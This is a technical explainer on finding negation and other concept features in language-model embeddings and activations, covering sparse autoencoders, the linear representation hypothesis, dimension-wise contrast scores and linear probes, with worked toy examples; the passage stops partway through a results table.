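# Locating Negation and Other Concept Features in Embedding and Activation Spaces

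## What is a concept feature, and why is negation a hard case?

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Everything the model does after that is arithmetic on vectors. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. They often ask whether some part of a vector represents a concept that a person could name, such as that the text is in French, that it mentions a particular bridge, or that the sentence is negated. They usually call such a part a feature.

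### Vectors and their parts

An embedding is the single vector that an encoder, a network built to summarise its input, outputs for a whole text or image. For example, in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) ran sentences such as "The project is not successful" through the text encoder BERT and averaged the final-layer vectors of all the tokens in each sentence to get its embedding.

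An activation is a vector inside the network, at a given layer and token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activations that researchers study most sit in the residual stream. This is the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write its final value as a sum:

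h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

Here E is the token's starting vector. Aᵢ is the output of layer i's attention step, which moves information between token positions. Mᵢ is the output of the layer's other step, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can examine what a single layer contributed, or remove that contribution and see what changes.

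A toy example helps with the remaining terms. Suppose a model had only three dimensions, and its activations at the end of two sentences were (the numbers are invented):

- "The project is successful": (1.0, 0.5, 2.0)
- "The project is not successful": (1.0, 3.5, 6.0)

A dimension is one coordinate of an activation, such as the third, which rises from 2.0 to 6.0 when "not" appears. A direction is a vector of length one, and it usually mixes several dimensions. The difference between the two activations is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of the change is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each activation by that direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives 1.9 for the first sentence and 6.9 for the second. This gap of 5 is wider than the gap in any one dimension.

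Suppose that "passed" and "failed" differ by (0, 4, −3). The component of this difference along the direction just found is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so a detector built from the "not" pair would miss "failed". Both pairs' differences lie in the plane formed by the second and third dimensions, which is a two-dimensional subspace.

A sparse autoencoder latent is a direction that a second, smaller network has learned from the activations of the first. The motive is the superposition hypothesis: a space with many dimensions has room for a far larger number of almost perpendicular directions, so a model could store more concepts than it has dimensions, and single dimensions would then mix several concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard method. An encoder computes the activity of each latent from the activation x, and a decoder rebuilds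 x from the active latents:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)  and  x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on total latent activity. The penalty pushes most fᵢ to zero on any given input. In the toy example, a latent with weights (0, 0.6, 0.8) and offset −1.9 would have activity 0 on the first sentence and 5 on the second. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Because up to 35% was missed, a concept with no latent of its own may still be present in the model.

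### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers look for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to a 2022 formulation by Nelson Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." On this view, an activation is a baseline plus a weighted sum of directions, one per concept, and each weight is the strength of its concept.

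That sentence can mean several things, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three. The first is that the differences within pairs such as "king" and "queen" are all parallel. The second is that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a probe's weights and the shift between two sentences are different kinds of mathematical object, which transform differently under a change of coordinates, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

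The hypothesis allows a concept to take up more than a single line. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah takes "linear" to mean that features add together and that a more intense feature is a longer vector. A feature that needs a plane can satisfy both conditions. Days of the week appear to be such a case. Some language models arrange them in a circle, and in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues predictably changed a model's output by moving its hidden state along the circle.

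Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, including a recurrent network that stores token position in concentric layers. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim specify the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the data set.

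The definition of a feature can greatly affect how well a probe detects it. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The information was in the model all along, but the first labels didn't match how it was represented. Results for negation therefore also depend a good deal on what the researcher counts as negation.

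### The forms of negation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) defines negation as relating an expression to another whose meaning is in some way opposed to it. The word or affix that expresses negation is the cue, and the part of the sentence whose meaning the cue alters is the scope. In "I do not call customer service often", an example from *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026), the cue is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". Because the scope includes "often", the speaker may well call customer service sometimes.

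*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) classifies forms of negation by whether the negation comes from a separate operator or from the meaning of the word itself.

| Form | Typical signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential (operator) | no, not, none | The project is not successful |
| Exclusion (operator) | besides, except; all, some | Every project except this one |
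| Affixal (operator) | un-, in-, dis-, -less | The project is unsuccessful |
| Implicit (word meaning) | refuse, deny, lack, fail | The project failed |
| Contrasting (word meaning) | fast and slow, north and south | The project is slow (against "fast") |

The borders of negation are not firm. Petcu and colleagues list "fail" as implicit negation because the word is negative by itself, whereas Karwa and Singh treat "passed" and "failed" as antonyms and classify them as "polarity", apart from negation. Exceptors such as "besides" are odd in another way, because they take items out of a set rather than oppose one statement to another.

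It matters which negation cues a study covers, because the most familiar ones are a small part of the whole. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, compiled 214 English cues, of which 167 are affixes, 36 are single words and 11 are phrases such as "no longer". Most earlier attempts to improve how models handle negation had targeted only "not", "n't" and "never". Spotting a cue also takes some care, because the "a" that negates "typical" in "atypical" is just the first letter of "attention".

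### Why "not" is unlike a topic

Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning it up makes the model write about the bridge. The search for a direction works much as hoped here because the concept has content of its own, which the direction can represent wherever the concept appears.

The word "not" has almost no content of its own. Zhou and colleagues compare two prompts that a model has to complete. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" can each independently push the answer towards "Italy". In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", adding the separate effects of "not" and "amphibian" does not help. "Not" can attach to any concept, so it favours no particular answer, and "amphibian" by itself, if anything, favours a wrong answer such as "frog".

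Negation is also hard because a network has to record what the cue applies to. "The soup is hot and the coffee is not" contains the same words as "The coffee is hot and the soup is not", so adding up one fixed vector per word gives the same total for both. That total can't show which item is negated. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the general problem of how networks that store information as sums of feature vectors might represent structured data.

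Negation changes meaning differently from case to case. "Not gas" suggests liquids and solids, while "not an amphibian" suggests mammals, birds and so on. The step from "gas" to "not gas" therefore may not be parallel to the step from "amphibian" to "not amphibian".

A search for negation could therefore turn up any of the following, and they are different things:

- a detector for the cue, active at "not" whatever comes next;
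- a marker on the negated phrase, which would distinguish the "hot" of "not hot" from any other "hot";
- a representation of the negated meaning, such as a vector for "not gas" that favours "solid" and "liquid".

Zhou and colleagues report signs of all three in two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both, attention carries information about "not" to the negated word, and later layers then build the combined meaning.

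Yanaka and Yamamoto provide some evidence that the cue is easier to extract from a model's activations than its scope. They gave two models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, ten worked examples of a task, extracted a vector from the models' activations, and inserted it into runs with no examples. They scored only sentences that the model had got right with the examples, so 100% would match its accuracy with them. With the vector inserted, accuracy at naming the cue was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3, while accuracy at marking the scope ranged from 0% to 50%.

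Yanaka and Yamamoto raise the possibility that part of the gap comes from the output format, since a scope usually runs to several tokens. The format probably does not explain the whole gap, because in GPT-J the vector had little effect even when the task was to give only the last word of the scope. A more basic limit is that these vectors represent a task, "find the cue", and a model that is only reading a negated sentence need not contain the same vector. The only negation cues in the sentences were also "not", "no" and "n't".

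### Four things "a negation feature" can mean

A researcher who reports a negation feature may be making any of four claims about a signal:

1. It is decodable: from the vector alone, a simple classifier can tell negated from affirmative inputs that it has not seen before.
2. It is specific: it follows negation itself, and not something that merely tends to accompany negation.
3. It is stable across wordings: it holds up when "not successful" gives way to "unsuccessful" or "failed", and when the sentence around the cue changes.
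4. It is used: changing the signal changes the model's output in the way that a change of negation should.

A signal can satisfy the first claim and none of the rest. In a set of pairs like the two project sentences, where the negated sentence is always one word longer, any direction that tracks sentence length will separate the two sides perfectly. But it also responds to "The project is very successful", so it is not specific. It is not stable, because "The project failed" is the same length as "The project succeeded". And if a researcher overwrites the length signal and the model still gives the same answer about whether the project succeeded, the model was not using that signal to handle negation.

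Each of these failures can also happen alone. As an example of failed specificity, Park and colleagues describe a probe for French trained on text in which the French passages are mostly about men. The probe can learn information about gender and still classify well.

Karwa and Singh ranked the dimensions of BERT embeddings by an importance score from 0 to 1. Dimension 544 ranked highest for pairs with and without "not", at 0.9987, while dimension 431 ranked highest for antonym pairs like "passed" and "failed", at 0.9977. This suggests that the location of negation may not be stable across the two forms. They could still share important dimensions, since 13 dimensions scored 0.8 or higher for the first kind of pair and more than 20 did for the second, and a difference in the top dimension is weak evidence about the others.

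The toy vectors show how a model can leave a signal unused. If the next layer's output depended only on the first coordinate, which is 1.0 in both sentences, the model would treat the sentences identically, however well the other two coordinates separated them. Lee and colleagues' proposed definition distinguishes between representing a feature and using it. A feature is linearly represented when some linear map predicts its label with an average error below a stated tolerance. Testing whether the model also uses the feature requires intervening on the activation.

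Below, "genuine feature" means a signal that meets all four conditions. This working standard has precedents. Templeton and colleagues require that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and that intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour. A separate note in Anthropic's 2024 update adds sensitivity, the chance that a detector fires when the concept is present, and describes it as harder to measure. A flawless detector for the word "not" would do well on the first test but have low sensitivity to negation, because it would miss "unable" and "failed".

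Most authors use "feature" more loosely. Lee and colleagues use it for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a model's representations. Templeton and colleagues call every unit of a sparse autoencoder a feature before testing what it does. So a paper that reports a negation feature may have shown only that negation is decodable.

The third condition is the most open to dispute. English expresses negation in several ways, and a model might well have one signal for "not" and another for "un-". Each could be specific and used by the model, but the first would then be more accurately called a feature for "not" rather than negation.

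## Which embedding dimensions change when a sentence is negated?

The simplest way to look for negation in an embedding is to compare sentences with and without "not" and see which dimensions change. A researcher collects minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the property under study, then encodes both sentences of each pair and subtracts one embedding from the other. Summarising the differences in each dimension over all the pairs gives that dimension's contrast score.

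The plainest summary is the mean. If tᵢₖ is the value of dimension k for the i-th affirmative sentence and nᵢₖ is its value for the negated version, the mean paired difference over N pairs is:

δₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ (nᵢₖ − tᵢₖ)

Subtracting one sentence's embedding from the other's removes much of what the two sentences share. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is not hot" are both about soup, so most of what the embeddings record about soup should cancel out. The topic would not cancel if the negated sentences were about soup and the affirmative ones about trains. Even with matched pairs, the difference still includes everything else that changes when "not" is added, such as sentence length.

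### Combining three tests into one score

A few extreme pairs can produce a large mean change, so researchers often use statistics that account for how consistent the change is across pairs. Karwa and Singh combine three such statistics. Their data set, LDSP-10, has 1,000 pairs for each of nine linguistic properties and 1,000 control pairs of unrelated sentences. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the pairs in batches of 100, and over 99% of those that Karwa and Singh checked by hand differed minimally and were in the right order. They acknowledge that simple, repetitive sentences were hard to avoid.

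The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether a dimension tends to move in the same direction across pairs. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Suppose that in five pairs negation changes a dimension by 0.3, 0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The only negative change is the smallest, so the positive ones hold ranks 2 to 5 and total 14 out of 15. If the dimension had no tendency to move in either direction, the total would average 7.5. The p-value is the probability of getting a total at least this far from 7.5 in that case. Here it is 0.125, which is weak evidence, but with 1,000 pairs even a tiny shift can have a very small p-value.

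Mutual information measures how much a dimension's value reveals about whether the sentence contains "not". Karwa and Singh sort the sentences into ten equal bins by their value in that dimension and calculate:

MI = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here x is the bin and y is whether the sentence is the negated or affirmative one in its pair. Mutual information is zero if every bin holds as many negated sentences as affirmative ones, and reaches its maximum of one bit if every bin holds only one kind. It can detect a dimension that negation pushes to both extremes, which the Wilcoxon test might miss, but it ignores which sentences are paired.

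Recursive feature elimination evaluates the dimensions together. It trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate affirmative from negated sentences, then repeatedly discards the dimensions with the smallest weights and retrains until 20 remain (25 in the versions that Karwa and Singh plot). Each remaining dimension's score is the size of its weight, and all other dimensions score zero. A dimension that changes consistently under negation can still be eliminated if another one provides the same information.

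The Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score is a weighted sum of the three:

EDIₖ = 0.6 × (−log pₖ) + 0.2 × Mₖ + 0.2 × Rₖ

Here pₖ is the Wilcoxon p-value, Mₖ is the mutual information and Rₖ is the elimination score. Karwa and Singh apply min-max scaling to each part before adding the parts together. Within each property, the dimension with the lowest value gets 0, the one with the highest gets 1, and the rest fall proportionally in between.

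This scaling gives some dimension a 1 on each part of the score, however small its effect is. The 0.9987 for BERT's dimension 544 therefore means that it came first, or nearly tied for first, on all three tests, but doesn't measure how large the shift was. In synonym pairs such as "calming" and "soothing", for example, either sentence could have come first, so there is little for a dimension to encode, and Karwa and Singh found no significant Wilcoxon differences. The top synonym dimension still scored 0.8751, just below the 0.8911 for intensifiers such as "surprisingly", which a classifier using all of BERT's dimensions detected with 99% accuracy.

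The top score on the control pairs was a more reassuring 0.3683, but the scoring method may have kept it low. Karwa and Singh report that all dimensions had equivalent Wilcoxon p-values on those pairs, so min-max scaling had no range to scale. If the Wilcoxon part of the score was therefore zero for every dimension, the highest possible score was 0.4.

The count of 13 negation dimensions scoring 0.8 or above is also partly a product of the formula. A dimension that elimination discards can score at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so only the 20 or 25 survivors could score higher, even if negation shifted hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions.

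### How few dimensions are enough?

Karwa and Singh's classification tests are better evidence that a few dimensions carry a lot of the signal. They trained a classifier on all the dimensions, then built another from the top of the EDI ranking, one dimension at a time, until it reached 95% of the full classifier's accuracy. They also tried the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions, and the top 25 dimensions for each of the other properties. For negation, the results were:

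| Model | Accuracy, all dimensions | Top dimensions needed for 95% of that | Accuracy, lowest 100 | Best accuracy from another property's top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9925 | 11 | 0.5800 | 0.9100 (tense) |
| GPT-2 | 0.9850 | 6 | 0.5450 | 0.9475 (intensifier) |
| MPNet | 0.9750 | 26 | 0.6025 | 0.8900 (factuality) |

The paper's summary of the top-dimension results gives an accuracy of about 0.93 for BERT and GPT-2 and 0.94 for MPNet. The BERT figure is slightly below 95% of 0.9925 (about 0.943), so the summary figures probably come from a different run.

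A handful of dimensions is therefore enough to detect "not" in sentences like these, but more may respond to it. The lowest-ranked dimensions of BERT and MPNet probably carry a little information about negation, though Karwa and Singh describe BERT's 0.58 as close to chance. The accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/400, which suggests a test set of 400 sentences, and guessing on that many would rarely score above 0.55.

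The results in the last column are harder to reconcile with the idea of negation dimensions. Adding "not" doesn't change a sentence's tense, yet 25 dimensions chosen for tense detected negation in BERT with 91% accuracy. Some dimensions rank highly for several properties. BERT's dimension 692 is in the top ten for both negation and intensifiers, each of which adds a word, and dimension 96 is in the top ten for both negation and antonyms. Almost any 25 dimensions might also do fairly well. A comparison with 25 random dimensions would help settle this, but Karwa and Singh do not report one.

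A classifier given the whole difference vector for a pair identified which of the ten sets the pair came from 86% of the time. This is some evidence that different edits shift BERT's embeddings in different ways. Negation may be distinguished by its pattern across many dimensions rather than by which few dimensions rank highest.

All these accuracies depend on how Karwa and Singh divided the sentences between training and testing. They do not say whether they kept both sentences of each pair in the same set. If not, a classifier could be trained on "The project is successful" and tested on "The project is not successful". A classifier that recognised the topic would then tend to give the wrong answer, because the two sentences always have opposite labels.

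Split pairs may explain some of the low scores. GPT-2's 100 lowest-ranked dimensions scored 0.3575 on synonym pairs, and MPNet's scored 0.3875 on pairs of active and passive sentences, both much further below 0.5 than chance would explain. But MPNet's lowest-ranked dimensions also scored 0.4125 on unrelated control sentences, which needs another explanation, so split pairs are only a suspected cause.

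If pairs were split between the training and test sets, the true accuracies for negation may be higher than the reported ones. Repetition in the generated sentences would instead inflate the reported accuracies, since a near copy of a training sentence with the same label is easy to classify. Karwa and Singh also do not say that they ranked the dimensions on training sentences alone. Including the test sentences in the ranking would inflate the accuracies of the top dimensions.

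### How close are a sentence and its negation?

A second kind of contrast score is based on similarity, usually measured by the cosine. The cosine of two embeddings is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used it to study encoders meant for any task, from search to clustering. The sentences came from STSB, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Cao rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and used an automatic tool to negate the first sentence in each pair. Cao then compared how close the encoders placed the original sentence to its negation and to the other sentence in the pair.

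When people had rated two sentences as very dissimilar (0 to 0.2), the first sentence's embedding was nearer to its negation's than to the second sentence's in 99.27% of cases, on average across encoders. For roughly similar pairs (0.6 to 0.8), the figure was 51.57%. Even for the pairs rated most similar (0.8 to 1), the negation was nearer almost a quarter of the time.

The 99.27% figure is weak evidence of a flaw, because "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are about the same horse and the same colour, and a person searching for one might well want to find the other. Cao also points out that the rating scale mostly rewards a shared topic. The paraphrases are stronger evidence. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96, yet eight of the nine encoders in Cao's example placed the first sentence closer to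 its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes encoders' difficulty with negation to how they are trained. Encoders infer a word's meaning from the words around it, and negated sentences and antonyms appear in much the same contexts as their opposites.

But word overlap may explain part of Cao's result. The polar bear sentence and its negation share seven of their eight distinct words, while the sentence and its paraphrase share only five of ten. An encoder that mostly tracked shared words would therefore place the sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, however it represented meaning.

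*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested this directly with nine encoder configurations. In all 180 comparisons, a small edit that reversed a sentence's meaning moved the embedding less than a complete rewording that preserved it. When Frias matched the two for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest encoders separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUROC is the probability that a random paraphrase scores as more similar than a random reversal, so 0.5 is chance.) Several others scored above 0.8 on one of the two tasks, but the encoder in the production system that Frias audited did no better than chance. Each condition had only ten pairs per task. Still, Cao's percentages do not measure how much information about negation an embedding contains.

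Translation is another way around the problem, because a translated sentence shares few words with either English version. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether encoders placed a translation nearer to the original English sentence or to an edited one, across more than 275 languages. No encoder was perfect, but negation was consistently easier to detect than the other three kinds of edit: swapping who did what to whom, substituting an antonym and substituting a more general word.

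Averaged over the four edits, accuracy fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), which compares negated sentences with randomly altered ones, also found that detection weakened as sentences got longer. One might expect this from an embedding that averages over tokens, because each token contributes less to a longer average. The LDSP-10 examples are mostly four to six words long, so the shifts that Karwa and Singh measured may be much larger than those in ordinary prose.

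### Splitting the cosine by dimension

Cao's similarity study leads to a contrast score because the cosine is a sum, with one term per dimension. For a sentence T and its paraphrase P, the term for dimension k is:

uₖ(T, P) = tₖpₖ / (|T| |P|)

Here tₖ and pₖ are the two sentences' values in dimension k, and |T| and |P| are the lengths of the vectors. The terms for T and its negation N have the same form. Subtracting one set from the other gives the triplet score:

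vₖ = uₖ(T, P) − uₖ(T, N)

The scores for all dimensions add up to cos(T, P) − cos(T, N). This total is positive when the encoder correctly places the sentence nearer to its paraphrase than to its negation, and a dimension with a large positive vₖ raises the total.

The following three invented embeddings all have length 1, so the denominators drop out:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
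|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence T | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Paraphrase P | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Negation N | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Paired difference, N − T | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Triplet score v | −0.16 | 0.48 | 0 |

The sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its paraphrase and 0.64 with its negation. The triplet scores add up to the difference, 0.32.

Negation switches on dimension 3, so a researcher looking for a marker of negation would want to find it. The paired difference detects it, but its triplet score is zero. For vectors of length 1, the triplet score simplifies to vₖ = tₖ(pₖ − nₖ), where tₖ is the affirmative sentence's own value. If tₖ is zero, the score is zero no matter how much negation changes the dimension.

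The sign of the triplet score can also mislead. Suppose a dimension is 0.5 in both the sentence and its paraphrase, and negation raises it to 0.7. Its score is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.1, even though only negation changed it. The score is positive only when negation moves a dimension towards zero or past it, relative to the paraphrase. In the table, dimension 1 has a negative score because the paraphrase changed it, although negation did not.

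These are faults if the aim is to locate negation. Cao's aim was to make encoders better at handling it without retraining them. Cao averages the triplet scores over many examples, divides by the largest average to get v̄ₖ, and gives each dimension the weight:

wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ)

The constant a controls how strongly the weights favour the high-scoring dimensions, and a = 0 weights all dimensions equally. In the toy example with a = 2, the weights are about 0.06, 0.83 and 0.11. Multiplying each embedding by these weights lowers the cosine similarity between the sentence and its negation from 0.64 to 0.05, and slightly raises the similarity between the sentence and its paraphrase, from 0.96 to above 0.99. The method works here without identifying dimension 3 as a marker of negation.

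The gains on real encoders were smaller. On STSB, where the task was to pick the paraphrase over the negation, average accuracy for the eight general-purpose encoders rose from 77.25% to 81.93%. The correlation between their similarity scores and human ratings fell slightly, from 86.63 to 85.66 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Cao suggests avoiding this loss by using the weights only for tasks that depend on negation.

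Cao also tried SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark in which an encoder must pick a paraphrase from three candidates that combine negation with antonyms. The weights from STSB raised average accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 58.64% to 61.02%, while new weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised it by 14.5 points. Part of this gap may come from fitting the benchmark's format, but the gap also suggests that the dimensions that help with a plain "not" are not enough when negation and antonyms interact.

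Because reweighting only rescales existing dimensions, the improvement shows that the embeddings already contained useful information that the ordinary cosine underused. That information may not all be about negation. A dimension that tracks exact wording will tend to score badly, since a paraphrase changes the wording more than "not" does, so some of the gain may come from giving such dimensions less weight. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* instead retrains encoders on contrasting sets of three sentences that a language model wrote. Retraining changes the embeddings themselves, so its success would be weaker evidence of where the original encoder stored negation.

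### Is the shift the same for every sentence?

A list of high-scoring dimensions does not show whether negation shifts the embeddings of different sentences in the same way. The mean paired difference δ can help, because dividing the whole vector by its length gives a direction. If the shift is consistent, adding δ to a new sentence's embedding should give a vector close to the embedding of its negation.

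Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tried a version of this on three multilingual encoders, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Many encoders scale their embeddings to length 1, so the embeddings all lie on a sphere, and adding a vector to one usually moves it off the sphere. They therefore treat negation as a movement along the sphere. They rotate each pair of embeddings so that the affirmative sentence is at a shared reference point, average the movements from that point to the negated sentences, and undo the rotation when they apply the average to a new sentence.

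Across seven languages, the predicted embeddings had a mean cosine of 0.788 with the embeddings of the actual negated sentences. Negation was more predictable than the other two changes tested, making a sentence conditional and making it polite. The 0.788 is hard to interpret by itself because a sentence's embedding is usually close to its negation's. In Cao's polar bear example, the cosine between the two was 0.93 to 0.97, so with those encoders, predicting no change would have scored higher than 0.788.

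Comparing the shifts directly avoids this problem. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for a range of concepts, using the text side of image-text encoders, and finds a mean cosine of 0.62 between the resulting differences. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine near zero. If each difference is the sum of a common part and a remainder unrelated to the others, 0.62 means that the common part makes up about 62% of the squared length, and the other 38% depends on the concept being negated.

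## What does a linear probe for negation find?

The mean paired difference δ turns labelled examples into a direction. Training a linear probe on the same vectors also gives a direction. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the probe, which multiplies each dimension by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = w·x + b

A probe for negation classifies a sentence as negated if its score is above zero. A dimension can get a large weight without carrying any information about negation, so the dimensions with the largest weights are not necessarily where the model stores negation.

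### Three ways to choose the weights

The simplest choice is the difference of means. If μ₁ is the average vector of the negated examples and μ₀ that of the affirmative ones, the weights are:

w = μ₁ − μ₀ = Δμ

With minimal pairs this is the same as δ, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also considers how much the vectors vary among examples with the same label:

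w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and its off-diagonal entries are positive where two dimensions tend to rise and fall together. These weights maximise (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw), which is the squared gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the variance of scores within a class.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability of negation, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and searches for the w and b that minimise:

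−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)|w|²

The first Σ sums over examples, and yᵢ is 1 for a negated example and 0 for an affirmative one. This sum penalises the probe for giving the correct label a low probability. The last term, regularisation, keeps the weights small.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that LDA and logistic regression find the same direction given unlimited data and two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes with the same covariance. With fewer examples than dimensions, logistic regression can often separate the training examples perfectly. As the regularisation weakens, it then tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. The difference of means ignores covariance, so it generally matches LDA only if the examples within a class vary equally in all directions.

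### A large weight on a dimension with no signal

Suppose that dimension 1 responds to negation and also to the formality of the sentence, while dimension 2 responds only to formality:

x₁ = negation signal + formality  and  x₂ = formality

Let the negation signal average 1 in negated sentences and −1 in affirmative ones, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. Formality averages 0 in both classes, with a variance of 4, and is unrelated to negation. Then, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

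Δμ = (2, 0)

Σ = [4.25, 4; 4, 4]  and  Σ⁻¹ = [4, −4; −4, 4.25]

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (8, −8), which is proportional to (1, −1)

Negation does not shift dimension 2, but that dimension gets as large a weight as dimension 1 because x₁ − x₂ removes formality and leaves only the negation signal. If the signal and formality are both Gaussian, a probe that uses the difference of means classifies about 69% of sentences correctly, and one that uses the discriminant weights classifies about 98% correctly.

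*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives this example in a different setting, where one channel of a brain recording picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. In their second example, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it. A channel with the signal can also get a small weight. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong part of the brain.

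Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σₓ, which they calculate over both classes together:

a = Σₓw

In the example, Σₓ is [5.25, 4; 4, 4]. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1.25, 0), which points along the mean shift. Sadeghi and Becker show that this works for LDA weights in general. The raw weights are for detecting negation, so a researcher who wants to know which dimensions change with negation should look at the mean shift or at the weights multiplied by Σₓ.

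The weights also depend on the researcher's settings. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to each diagonal entry. In the example above, this makes the weights proportional to (4 + λ, −4). Dimension 2's weight is half the size of dimension 1's when λ is 4, and a tenth of the size when λ is 36.

Karwa and Singh's recursive feature elimination ranks dimensions by logistic regression weights, so a dimension that only cancels noise could survive to the last 20. It would still get a low EDI score, because the Wilcoxon test and mutual information measure each dimension separately and would detect almost no signal in it.

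Probe weights may also be less reproducible than mean-difference directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, a 2026 study, split its examples into halves by topic and fitted both kinds of direction to each half. On English text, the mean-difference directions from the two halves agreed at 0.858 in one model and 0.877 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.516 and 0.676 for probe weights. The size of the gap may depend on the regularisation, which the study did not vary.

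The choice of direction matters when researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its output. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions lying between a regularised discriminant and the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that changed the output most were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) train probes to check that two classes differ, but build their intervention vectors from class means.

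### Traces of "not" in neighbouring words

Much early work on negation used probes trained on BERT and similar encoders. *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations* (Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues, 2020) tested whether "not" leaves a trace in the vectors of other words. It used 1,000 sentence pairs from templates and 400 from SICK, a crowdsourced data set, with pairs such as "The boy is playing the piano" and "The boy is not playing the piano". A logistic regression probe had to predict whether a sentence was negated from the vector of one word (the verb, subject or object).

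Celikkanat and colleagues trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest, averaging over 20 runs. They kept all occurrences of a word on the same side of the split, so the probe could not succeed by remembering particular words. BERT's accuracies were as follows, with the templates first and SICK second:

| Layer | Verb | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.70 |
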